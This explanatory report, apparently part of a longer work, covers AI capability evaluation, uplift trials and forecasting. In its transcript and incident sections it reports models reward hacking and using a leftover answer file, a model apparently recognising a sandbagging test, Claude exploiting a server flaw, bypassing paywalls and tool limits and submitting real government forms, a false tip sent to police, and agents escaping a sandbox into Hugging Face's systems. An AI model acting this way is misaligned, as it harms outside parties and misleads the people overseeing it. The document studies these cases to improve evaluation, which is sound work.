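Repeated runs are as necessary here as in red-teaming. For the 200 runs, 10 on each of 20 networks, the simplest formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 33 per cent. That interval is too narrow because the formula treats the runs as independent, as evaluators without statistical training often do, when runs on one network mostly give information about that network. AISI has published a statistical tool for data grouped like this, and another that spends more runs where the estimate is still uncertain. But a confidence interval only accounts for chance, so if something in the setup is wrong, more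 runs will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number.

The evaluator sorts the 146 failures by how they ended. In 60, the model reached the token limit while still working. In 36, it gave up or submitted a wrong answer. The other 50 were all the runs on five tasks that the model never solved.

The model succeeded in 36 per cent of its runs on the other tasks. At that rate, it would fail all 10 runs of a task only about 1 per cent of the time, so five such tasks are worth checking, though they might simply be hard. The transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did, show that the remote login tool timed out in all 50 runs. The evaluator then runs a script that carries out a known correct solution. It also fails, which shows that the tool is broken. After the repair, the model succeeds in 18 of the 50 runs, and the total number of successful runs rises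 to 72.

The evaluator next examines the token limit, which stopped 80 runs, including 20 of the repeated ones. The transcripts show that the model was still making progress when these runs stopped. The evaluator lets them continue up to 50 million tokens, and 48 succeed. Doubling that limit adds only four more successes. Because the success rate has leveled off, the evaluator can say that more tokens alone would help little with this harness. If the rate were still rising, the score would be only a lower bound.

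Finally, the evaluator reads the successful attempts. In 14 of them, the model found an answer file that the person who built the task had forgotten to delete.

| What the evaluator did | Successes in 200 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, limit of 10 million tokens, one tool broken | 54 | 27% |
| Repaired the tool | 72 | 36% |
| Raised the limit to 50 million tokens | 120 | 60% |
| Raised the limit to 100 million tokens | 124 | 62% |
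| Counted the 14 runs that used the answer file as failures | 110 | 55% |

Counting those 14 runs as failures gives a success rate of 55 per cent, and leaving them out gives 59 per cent. Deleting the file and repeating the runs would be better than either adjustment. By either estimate, the model's real success rate is about twice what the evaluator first measured. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 50 per cent, the broken tool and the low limit would have prevented those safeguards from being applied.

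### Reading the transcripts

Real evaluations produce errors of the same size. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes were reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators who read only the failures, to look for broken tools, will miss these false successes, so their corrections can only raise a model's score.

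Transcripts can also show whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, by telling it that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52 per cent of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. The scores alone would not have revealed this. Because the model may have recognised the test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it does not suspect one.

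Nobody can read all the transcripts, so evaluators now use models to search them, and the way they set up the search is a further source of error. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests. All of these cases came from evaluations built by one partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that had also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic noticed these runs only while gathering transcripts for METR.

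Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original mistake was in the list of what to search, so reading the first 141,000 transcripts more carefully wouldn't have corrected it. Investigators need archival skills as well as programming skills, because they have to establish what records exist before they interpret them.

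### When a test reaches real people

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a different kind of failure, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tools. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

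Some of the mistakes behind the incidents described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* were ordinary. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of another form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In a third test, Haiku carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Haiku sent the police a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms.

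Someone who has tested software against live services would probably have anticipated some of this. If a practice form fails to load, the test should stop, and the model should have no route to the real one. A random selection of web pages will include some where a false message does harm. Evaluators also need to monitor tests as they run. Haiku sent its tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did no damage, but they called the two-month delay "unacceptable." This work requires skills in systems engineering and incident response, and an excellent designer of test questions may have neither.

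Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access in its internal evaluations and moving some tests offline or no longer running them. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company also built tools to detect and block such behaviour, which blocked all the reported cases. Testing the tools on those cases is a reasonable first check, but it is weak evidence that they will block new ones, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't report scores on tasks they used to adjust prompts.

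In August, AISI reported a worse incident of its own, in which agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the steps it took before resuming its highest-risk tests, including tightening internet controls, monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidering how it designs evaluations. AISI is one of the most experienced testing teams in the world, but it had been less skilled at containment than at measurement, so a regulator should probably ask testers for evidence of both skills.

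Containment makes tests less accurate. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which protected outsiders but denied the models resources that a real attacker would have. Evaluators have to decide how much danger to accept for the sake of realism, and then report that choice. They also have duties to the people their tests affect. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents. An evaluation team therefore needs to know whom a stray test has reached and how to contact them.

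### The limits of experts as graders and baselines

In much of today's grading, domain experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, a language model applies it to thousands of answers, and the evaluators check the model's grades against those of human experts. This makes the experts' judgment the final standard, so the method depends on that judgment being right.

Suppose a model attempts 100 difficult physics calculations and gets 98 right. If graders rely on expert solutions that contain mistakes, and therefore mark five correct answers wrong, the model will appear to have failed seven times instead of twice. As models improve, errors in the answer key will account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

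Graders therefore need to be able to rework a disputed answer from scratch and admit when their own solution was wrong. They should also recheck some of the answers marked right, because rechecking only those marked wrong can raise the score but not lower it. This is possible in physics, where two people can go through a calculation line by line. Other fields may have no answer that would settle a dispute, as the psychiatrists' severity ratings showed.

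Experts also serve as baselines against which evaluators compare a model's score. The best-known example is *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to fit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts on the questions matched to them. Later models have scored higher, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

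An expert average of 22 per cent is hard to interpret. Practical virology may be so specialised that even a well-matched expert has met only a fraction of the problems, or the participants may have had too little time or motivation. The AI Security Institute lists the choices that shape a baseline, including how long people get, whether they can use the internet, what incentive they have to do well, and how their expertise relates to the risk. Nobody can check a claim that a model performs "above expert level" unless the evaluator reports these choices. Comparing the model's score with the experts' also can't show whether a novice could use the model's advice in a laboratory, which takes a trial with human participants.

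If specialists answer fewer than a quarter of these virology questions correctly, one specialist's unaided opinion isn't enough to grade a model's answer. A qualified grader for such questions knows how to check the answer by searching the literature, consulting someone who has done the procedure, or running a harmless version of it.

Models may also come to rival experts at choosing which experiment to run next. Evaluators need this skill for elicitation because they have a limited budget and many possible prompts, tools and settings to try. If a strong model chose better than human specialists, evaluators who searched by hand would find less of the tested model's ability than those who let the strong model run the search, and a record of good instincts about experiments would become weaker evidence that someone is qualified. The strong model's advantage would probably be greatest where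 there is a score to improve. There is no such feedback for deciding which danger to investigate or whether a high score came from a shortcut. Using a model to direct tests of itself or a closely related model is also risky, because the model could hide an ability by steering the search away from it. Evaluators could use a model from another developer, or plant a known weakness and check whether the search finds it.

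### What follows from a result

The last step is to say what the result means for the decision, which is easy to overstate or understate. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre interpreted the Zero Energy test carefully. According to Help Net Security, he said it did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely," compromise some share of British company networks on their own. To draw that conclusion, he needed to know how the test range differed from real networks. It had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and its software patches dated from before September 2026. He also needed to know how well real British organisations protect themselves, which no test of a model can show.

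An attack can be affordable even when the success rate is low, though evaluators with less experience often report a low rate as reassuring. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker who can keep trying will pay about $400 on average for a success. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, along with the tools, the budget and the checks for cheating and refusals.

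Conclusions from testing also go out of date. The AI Security Institute identifies changes that may call for another test, such as connecting the model to a new tool, letting customers train it further, or someone else finding a better way to use it. Evaluators should therefore state the conditions that would invalidate their conclusion. Someone has to keep watching for those conditions, which takes more patience than a week of testing before release.

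### Working inside a developer's live systems

Some of the most important risks arise from how developers use their own models, and an outsider testing a finished model can't see them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements that give evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After its own incidents, Anthropic signed an initial eight-week agreement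 with METR, with an option to extend it.

Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents can do, and whether the models are aligned. Each requires different skills. Testing a monitor means imitating a misbehaving agent and seeing whether anyone notices, which is close to red-teaming. Checking restrictions is ordinary security engineering, except that the evaluator must avoid breaking systems the company needs for its business. Assessing alignment over a model's whole life requires knowledge of how companies train models. Anthropic, for example, said after the website incidents that it was repairing training environments that had rewarded Claude for working around restrictions on its tools. An evaluator who had never trained a model might not know to check those environments.

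Much of the evidence inside a company comes from what people say. A security lead may sincerely describe a process for handling alerts that staff stopped following months ago. Evaluators can check by picking some real alerts and tracing what happened to each one. Accountants and safety inspectors do this routinely, but most AI researchers have never had to. Embedded evaluators also have to write for the public about confidential systems. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have a narrow right to remove sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps control of the text and says whether anything removed matters to the conclusions. Evaluators therefore need to judge which details are dangerous and be firm enough to refuse deletions that only spare the company embarrassment.

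The OpenAI investigation showed how quickly the work can outgrow a small team. The investigators couldn't question the model involved, had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and faced so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Managing such agents is becoming a distinct skill. An investigator might hide some known cases of misbehaviour in the logs and count how many the agents miss, to get a rough idea of how much to trust their other findings. Charnock and colleagues expect the range of required expertise to keep growing and suggest that several organisations share an assessment when one doesn't have enough.

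## Human uplift studies: the skills of running a controlled trial

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. A model's score on a virology test can't show this, because someone who has never used a pipette may fail even with excellent written advice, and may not know what to ask.

The strongest uplift studies are randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the AI at random. Medicine and economics have used such trials for decades, so a good trial statistician already knows much of the job. But an AI model can change during a trial, and people in the comparison group may be able to use it on their phones. Few people have experience of these problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. Seven had doctorates,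 six had master's degrees and three had bachelor's degrees, so a regulator who required a doctorate would have excluded more than half of them. Ten had worked on only one such study. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 12 had specialists in the subject on the team and 8 had social scientists.

Some organisations use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, while others use it only for help with causing harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word implies improvement, although AI may make no difference or make people perform worse.

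### The steps of a trial

Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biology, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

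Turning a broad worry into a question that a trial can answer is a job for a threat analyst. "Could AI help a terrorist make a pathogen?" covers too many routes for one trial. Active Site asked only whether AI helps beginners do standard laboratory work, and left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

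The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI, because an attacker without a chatbot could still search the web. This was simple to arrange until search engines began putting AI answers above their results. A trial now needs a network engineer as well as someone trained in experimental design. Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the network, and let people read forums but not post. It couldn't control what they did at home, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists as a particular weakness of uplift trials. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted they had occasionally used AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

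Recruiting people for a trial requires an ethics reviewer. An independent ethics board approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment to it, and participants could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. A trial about dangerous skills also raises the question of whether its published results would help an attacker, which few medical ethics boards face. Active Site put that question to an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board, but neither had authority over the design.

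A statistician with no other role in the trial should randomly assign participants to groups. If staff or participants could choose, the keenest people might end up with the AI, and nobody could separate the effect of their keenness from that of the model. Active Site's independent statistician used a program that drew on a public source of random numbers, so that an outsider could check for tampering. The staff never saw the assignment list.

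Next, a bench scientist and a biosafety officer have to find a safe task that demands the same skills as the dangerous one. Active Site used materials that don't cause disease, and chose tasks whose products couldn't be combined into a complete project. The bench scientist also sets the pass marks, which is hard to do well. So few people passed the first task that, on the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the condition for moving on. They later lowered the pass mark for producing a virus, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They made this second change before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured either.

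The same reasoning applies to grading. Two coordinators with no role in designing or analysing the trial collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone measured them. No placebo exists for a chatbot, so participants know whether they have one, and some of the measured effect may come from their expectations of AI.

The statistician writes down the analysis method before learning who was in which group, because the choice of method can change the main finding. In Active Site's trial, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. When they are counted as failures, 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the remaining participants, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant. The plan had made the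 first analysis the main one, so the team could not pick the more striking result afterwards.

A report should let readers judge all of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks authors to state which effects their experiment was too small to detect. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that developers' system cards often make it hard to tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

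Somebody also has to manage 153 people, their samples and a laboratory for eight weeks. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's leaders writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a dedicated team of four more than a year. The essay argues that the main barrier to running more of these trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, and that money matters less. Having run a trial on this scale demonstrates operational skill, which a degree does little to show.

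### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and the organisers want to know whether AI raises that to 25 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level), and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). A standard formula gives the number of people per group:

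n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, a is 1.96 for a 5 per cent significance level, and b is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. The first part is 2.8 squared, or about 7.85, and the second is 0.09 + 0.1875, or 0.2775. The difference between the rates is 0.15, which squared is 0.0225. Since 7.85 × 0.2775 ÷ 0.0225 is just under 97, the trial needs 97 people per group, or 194 in all.

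With 20 people per group, the same rise would typically produce 2 successes without AI and 5 with it. Fisher's exact test, the usual choice when successes are few, gives a p-value of 0.41 for that result, so a difference at least that large would often arise by chance. If 2 people in the internet group succeeded, 9 in the AI group would have to succeed for the difference to be significant by this test. A trial of this size has about a one in seven chance of detecting a real rise from 10 to 25 per cent with Fisher's test, or about one in four by the simpler formula. A report of "no significant uplift" from such a trial is therefore nearly uninformative. For example, a result of 2 against 5 is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by 8 percentage points or raising it by 38.

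A stricter significance level requires a larger trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a level of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, and at that level the trial in the example needs 165 people per group.

The formula depends on a guess at how many people will succeed without AI, which a statistician can't supply. Active Site's organisers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete three core tasks. For 90 per cent power in a test that looked only for improvement, they calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, a trial with a 6.6 per cent baseline needs nearly 320 people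 per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

A small pilot, probably at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, had the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most volunteers without AI completed the protocol, which left AI little room to help. A task that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails is a poor test of uplift, and researchers can find out in advance by trying the task on people like the intended participants. Experienced biologists can't judge the difficulty by introspection. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict Active Site's result. The median virologist expected 30 per cent of the internet group to succeed, more than four times the true figure.

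### Trials in biology

Active Site's main result was negative. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but poor evidence against a moderate one, and it provides little information about models released since.

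The paper also records who did what, which is more useful for judging competence than a list of degrees would be. Eight of the twelve authors collected data, four analysed it, and only one did both. Staff at SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins University and several AI companies helped with design or operations.

A second trial, with many of the same models, had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology questions and programming tasks. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, or at SecureBio. The novices were right about 5 per cent of the time without AI and over 17 per cent with it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while expert virologists average 22 per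 cent.

The abstract reports this as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures). Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. A policymaker might miss the difference, though a reader with statistical training would notice it.

The design has other weaknesses that a trial specialist would probably have caught. Ten participants switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so they could predict which came next. The expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which makes it harder to conclude that AI helped novices outperform experts. On one long task, novices without AI did slightly better than those with it, probably because both groups had received the key scientific paper, so the comparison group already had the help AI might have provided. Zhang and colleagues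 report this last problem themselves, and say they accidentally left out a section of the instructions.

These two trials don't contradict each other. Answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The novices may also have used the AI badly. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a struggling cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. In the computer trial, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. An evaluator who had run only one of these trials might have reported a large danger or almost none, depending on which one it was.

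Developers run their own trials, mostly on planning, and publish fewer details. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the results (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2025, Anthropic reported that people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Those results contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The framework classes them as descriptive, meaning they came without a statistical test. The ratios also don't show the starting point, and a rise from 10 to 25 per cent has different consequences from a rise from 30 to 75 per cent, though the ratio is the same. An earlier laboratory trial at Anthropic, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. If it split them evenly, the result could have been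 statistically significant only if everyone succeeded with AI and nobody did without it.

| Trial | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, laboratory (2025) | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | Laboratory work | Slight trend in favour of AI, too small to test |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Not in the framework's summary | Planning | Scores 2.53 times as high with AI |
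| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and programming | About 5% right without AI, over 17% with it |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 6.6% finished without AI, 5.2% with it |

### Trials in cybersecurity

The published human trials in cybersecurity are less useful for judging risk than those in biology, where a person still has to do the lab work. Models can now attack simulated networks on their own, so testing the model directly shows more of the risk. But many attackers will work alongside a model, and measuring what they gain would require a trial.

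*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that participants got better at spotting intrusions in network data when they worked with a language model, and that they reported learning a lot. Spotting intrusions is a defensive skill, and self-reported learning is weak evidence. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one hacking newcomer who used an AI tool with contestants in a hacking competition. The newcomer solved four of five puzzles, but she was also the researcher and had a background in systems engineering. The study can therefore suggest what a larger trial should look for, but it can't estimate an average effect.

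*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which tests whether AI helps people repair vulnerable code, has the best design of the three. Each participant repairs two programs with AI and two without, in an order that balances the programs across the group, with 30 minutes for each. Participants can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. A hidden set runs once, when they submit, to catch repairs that pass the visible tests without removing the flaw. Writing the hidden tests takes a security engineer who can anticipate such repairs from both people and models.

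Realism remains a problem. An interviewee who was running a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the laboratory isn't realistic, nobody will care about the uplift. The same team noticed a model beginning to refuse requests it had earlier accepted, because the developer had updated it and the researchers no longer had access to the old version. A trial that runs for months needs an engineer who can get a fixed copy of the model, or at least record what changed and when.

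### METR's trial with software developers

METR wanted to know how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because faster programming could speed up AI research. Its 2025 trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Because the trial randomized tasks rather than developers, it could compare each developer's work with and without AI, so 16 people could provide a useful answer. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract by Joel Becker and colleagues, which also compares the predicted effect of AI with the measured one.

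| Who estimated | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent, but even the low end contradicted the predictions, which had all been of a speedup. The developers' second estimate is the most troubling result for anyone who would judge uplift by asking users. They had finished the tasks and knew the projects intimately, yet they still believed that AI had saved them time. They could feel how hard each task was, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken with AI if they had done it without, or the reverse. Kahneman and Klein's condition of clear feedback was not met, so the developers' long experience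 didn't help.

METR began repeating its trial with newer tools in August 2025, but told readers not to rely on the result. Its February 2026 update (METR, 2026) covers more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the newcomers, the estimate was 4 per cent less. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people who gained most from AI had begun to avoid the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant to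 take part.

Random assignment can't fix this, since it only balances the tasks that people submit. To notice the problem, someone has to talk to participants and ask what is missing from the data, a skill that economists and survey researchers train for. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either entirely with or entirely without AI. It acknowledges that assigning developers this way would make refusals to take part a bigger problem and reduce statistical power.

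*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found a speedup of 6 per cent overall, 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. These figures help show who benefits, but they can't account for tasks that developers never submitted. The analysis was possible only because METR had published its data, which few developers of AI models do for their own trials.

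METR has also gone back to asking people, with more care. In a survey from May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR doubts the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had in mind the earlier gap between what people felt and what the trial measured. Knowing about this bias may have made their estimates more accurate or pushed them too low, and we can't tell which from the survey.

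### Whose uplift to measure

One objection to all these trials is that their results depend on who takes part. If students, beginners and professionals gain different amounts from the same model, the choice of participants partly determines the result, and an evaluator could produce a reassuring finding by recruiting people whom AI can't help much.

Some direct evidence supports the objection. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI gave the same biological planning questions to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts may gain more because they can ask a precise question and recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped the beginners in their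 study.

Their own data don't confirm it. In the trial, neither biology nor AI experience changed how much the models helped people to grow cells. But nobody with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice could join, so the trial compared beginners with slightly more experienced beginners. It doesn't show how much the models would help someone with a biology degree and two years of laboratory work.

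Participants' skill with AI also affects how much uplift a trial measures. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI will show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. A patient attacker would have time to learn. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before its trial. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial already knew how to write prompts and test language models, so they were novices only in biology. The word "novice" in a report's title can therefore describe people with quite different levels of AI skill.

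Researchers cannot recruit the terrorists and criminals who matter most in these studies, so they have to use stand-ins, such as students paid by the hour, whose motives and patience differ. Even when the right people can be recruited, they may cost too much. One researcher studying AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Someone who knows the threat should choose the participants in an uplift study. One reason to test beginners is that there are far more of them, so a model that made beginners dangerous would make many people dangerous. But people with partial training need less help, so a model would probably make them dangerous sooner, and a trial of beginners would give a late warning. The two groups need different trials, and a good result with one shouldn't reassure anyone about the other.

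The Active Site trial leader who wrote the METR essay accepts much of this criticism. The trial covered one threat, and it measured the model and its users together, so it may have underestimated what people will do once they have learned to use AI well. But the essay defends trials with novices as a baseline, because experts had disagreed widely about what untrained people can do in a laboratory, and there is now a number to compare later models against. Active Site expected to have data from a new trial with novices in 2026, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a page that recruits research fellows. The page asks applicants for biology knowledge or experience and the ability to handle information that could help an attacker.

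Trials with experts are harder because specialists are scarce, differ greatly from one another, and would work on new problems for which nobody has set a pass mark. Having each expert do one task with AI and a matched task without it, as in the trial on repairing code, removes much of the effect of differences between people. But researchers must then find two tasks of equal difficulty and stop what an expert learns in the first from helping with the second. The essay recommends starting pilots of such designs now, and running large trials about twice a year, separately from product launches. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory.

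## Capability forecasting: how a track record is scored

Evaluators often need months to prepare a test, and developers release new models in the meantime, so evaluators have to estimate what models will be able to do by the time the test is ready. The AI Security Institute made such an estimate when it built Zero Energy, and the estimate was wrong. Anyone can later compare these estimates with what happened and score a forecaster's track record.

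### What forecasters produce

A capability forecast can be a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that a developer will raise its rating of a model's biological risk this year. It can also be a number with a range around it, such as next December's best score on a coding test, or a median date, by which the forecaster thinks a milestone is as likely as not to have happened. Some forecasters write scenarios, which are stories about how events might unfold. Readers can score only the dated numbers in a scenario.

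Evaluators use forecasts to set the difficulty of new tests, to decide when to test again, and to judge when a model may reach a danger threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete tasks that take a human 24 hours, and today's best model can complete tasks that take 3 hours. The threshold is three doublings away, which is a year if task length doubles every four months and nine months if it doubles every three. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer can wait six months before starting in the first case but only three in the second, so a one-month error in the doubling time halves how long it can wait.

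### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, and only the first and third happen, the score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.14.

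| Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.137 |

Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions, so this forecaster's 0.137 is better, since lower scores are better. Most of the 0.137 came from the one event that didn't happen, even though the forecast for it was only 0.6.

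If an event has a true chance q and a forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term comes from the event's own randomness, which no forecaster can remove. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21 on an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, but almost zero on a near-certain one. A Brier score therefore means little unless other people answered the same questions, because anyone can get a low score by choosing easy ones.

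Scores from different competitions may also use different scales. Brier's original formula counts the error on both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs forecasting studies, adopted a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100 per cent, with 50 for coin-flip guessing and 100 for perfect foresight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) explains that the new scale leaves the rankings unchanged.

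Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone gives 50 events a probability of 0.8, about 40 of them should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. When 30 per cent of a set of events happen, a person who says 0.3 for every one of them is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also takes many forecasts to check. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a probability of 0.8 will see six or fewer happen about 12 per cent of the time, which an examiner might mistake for overconfidence.

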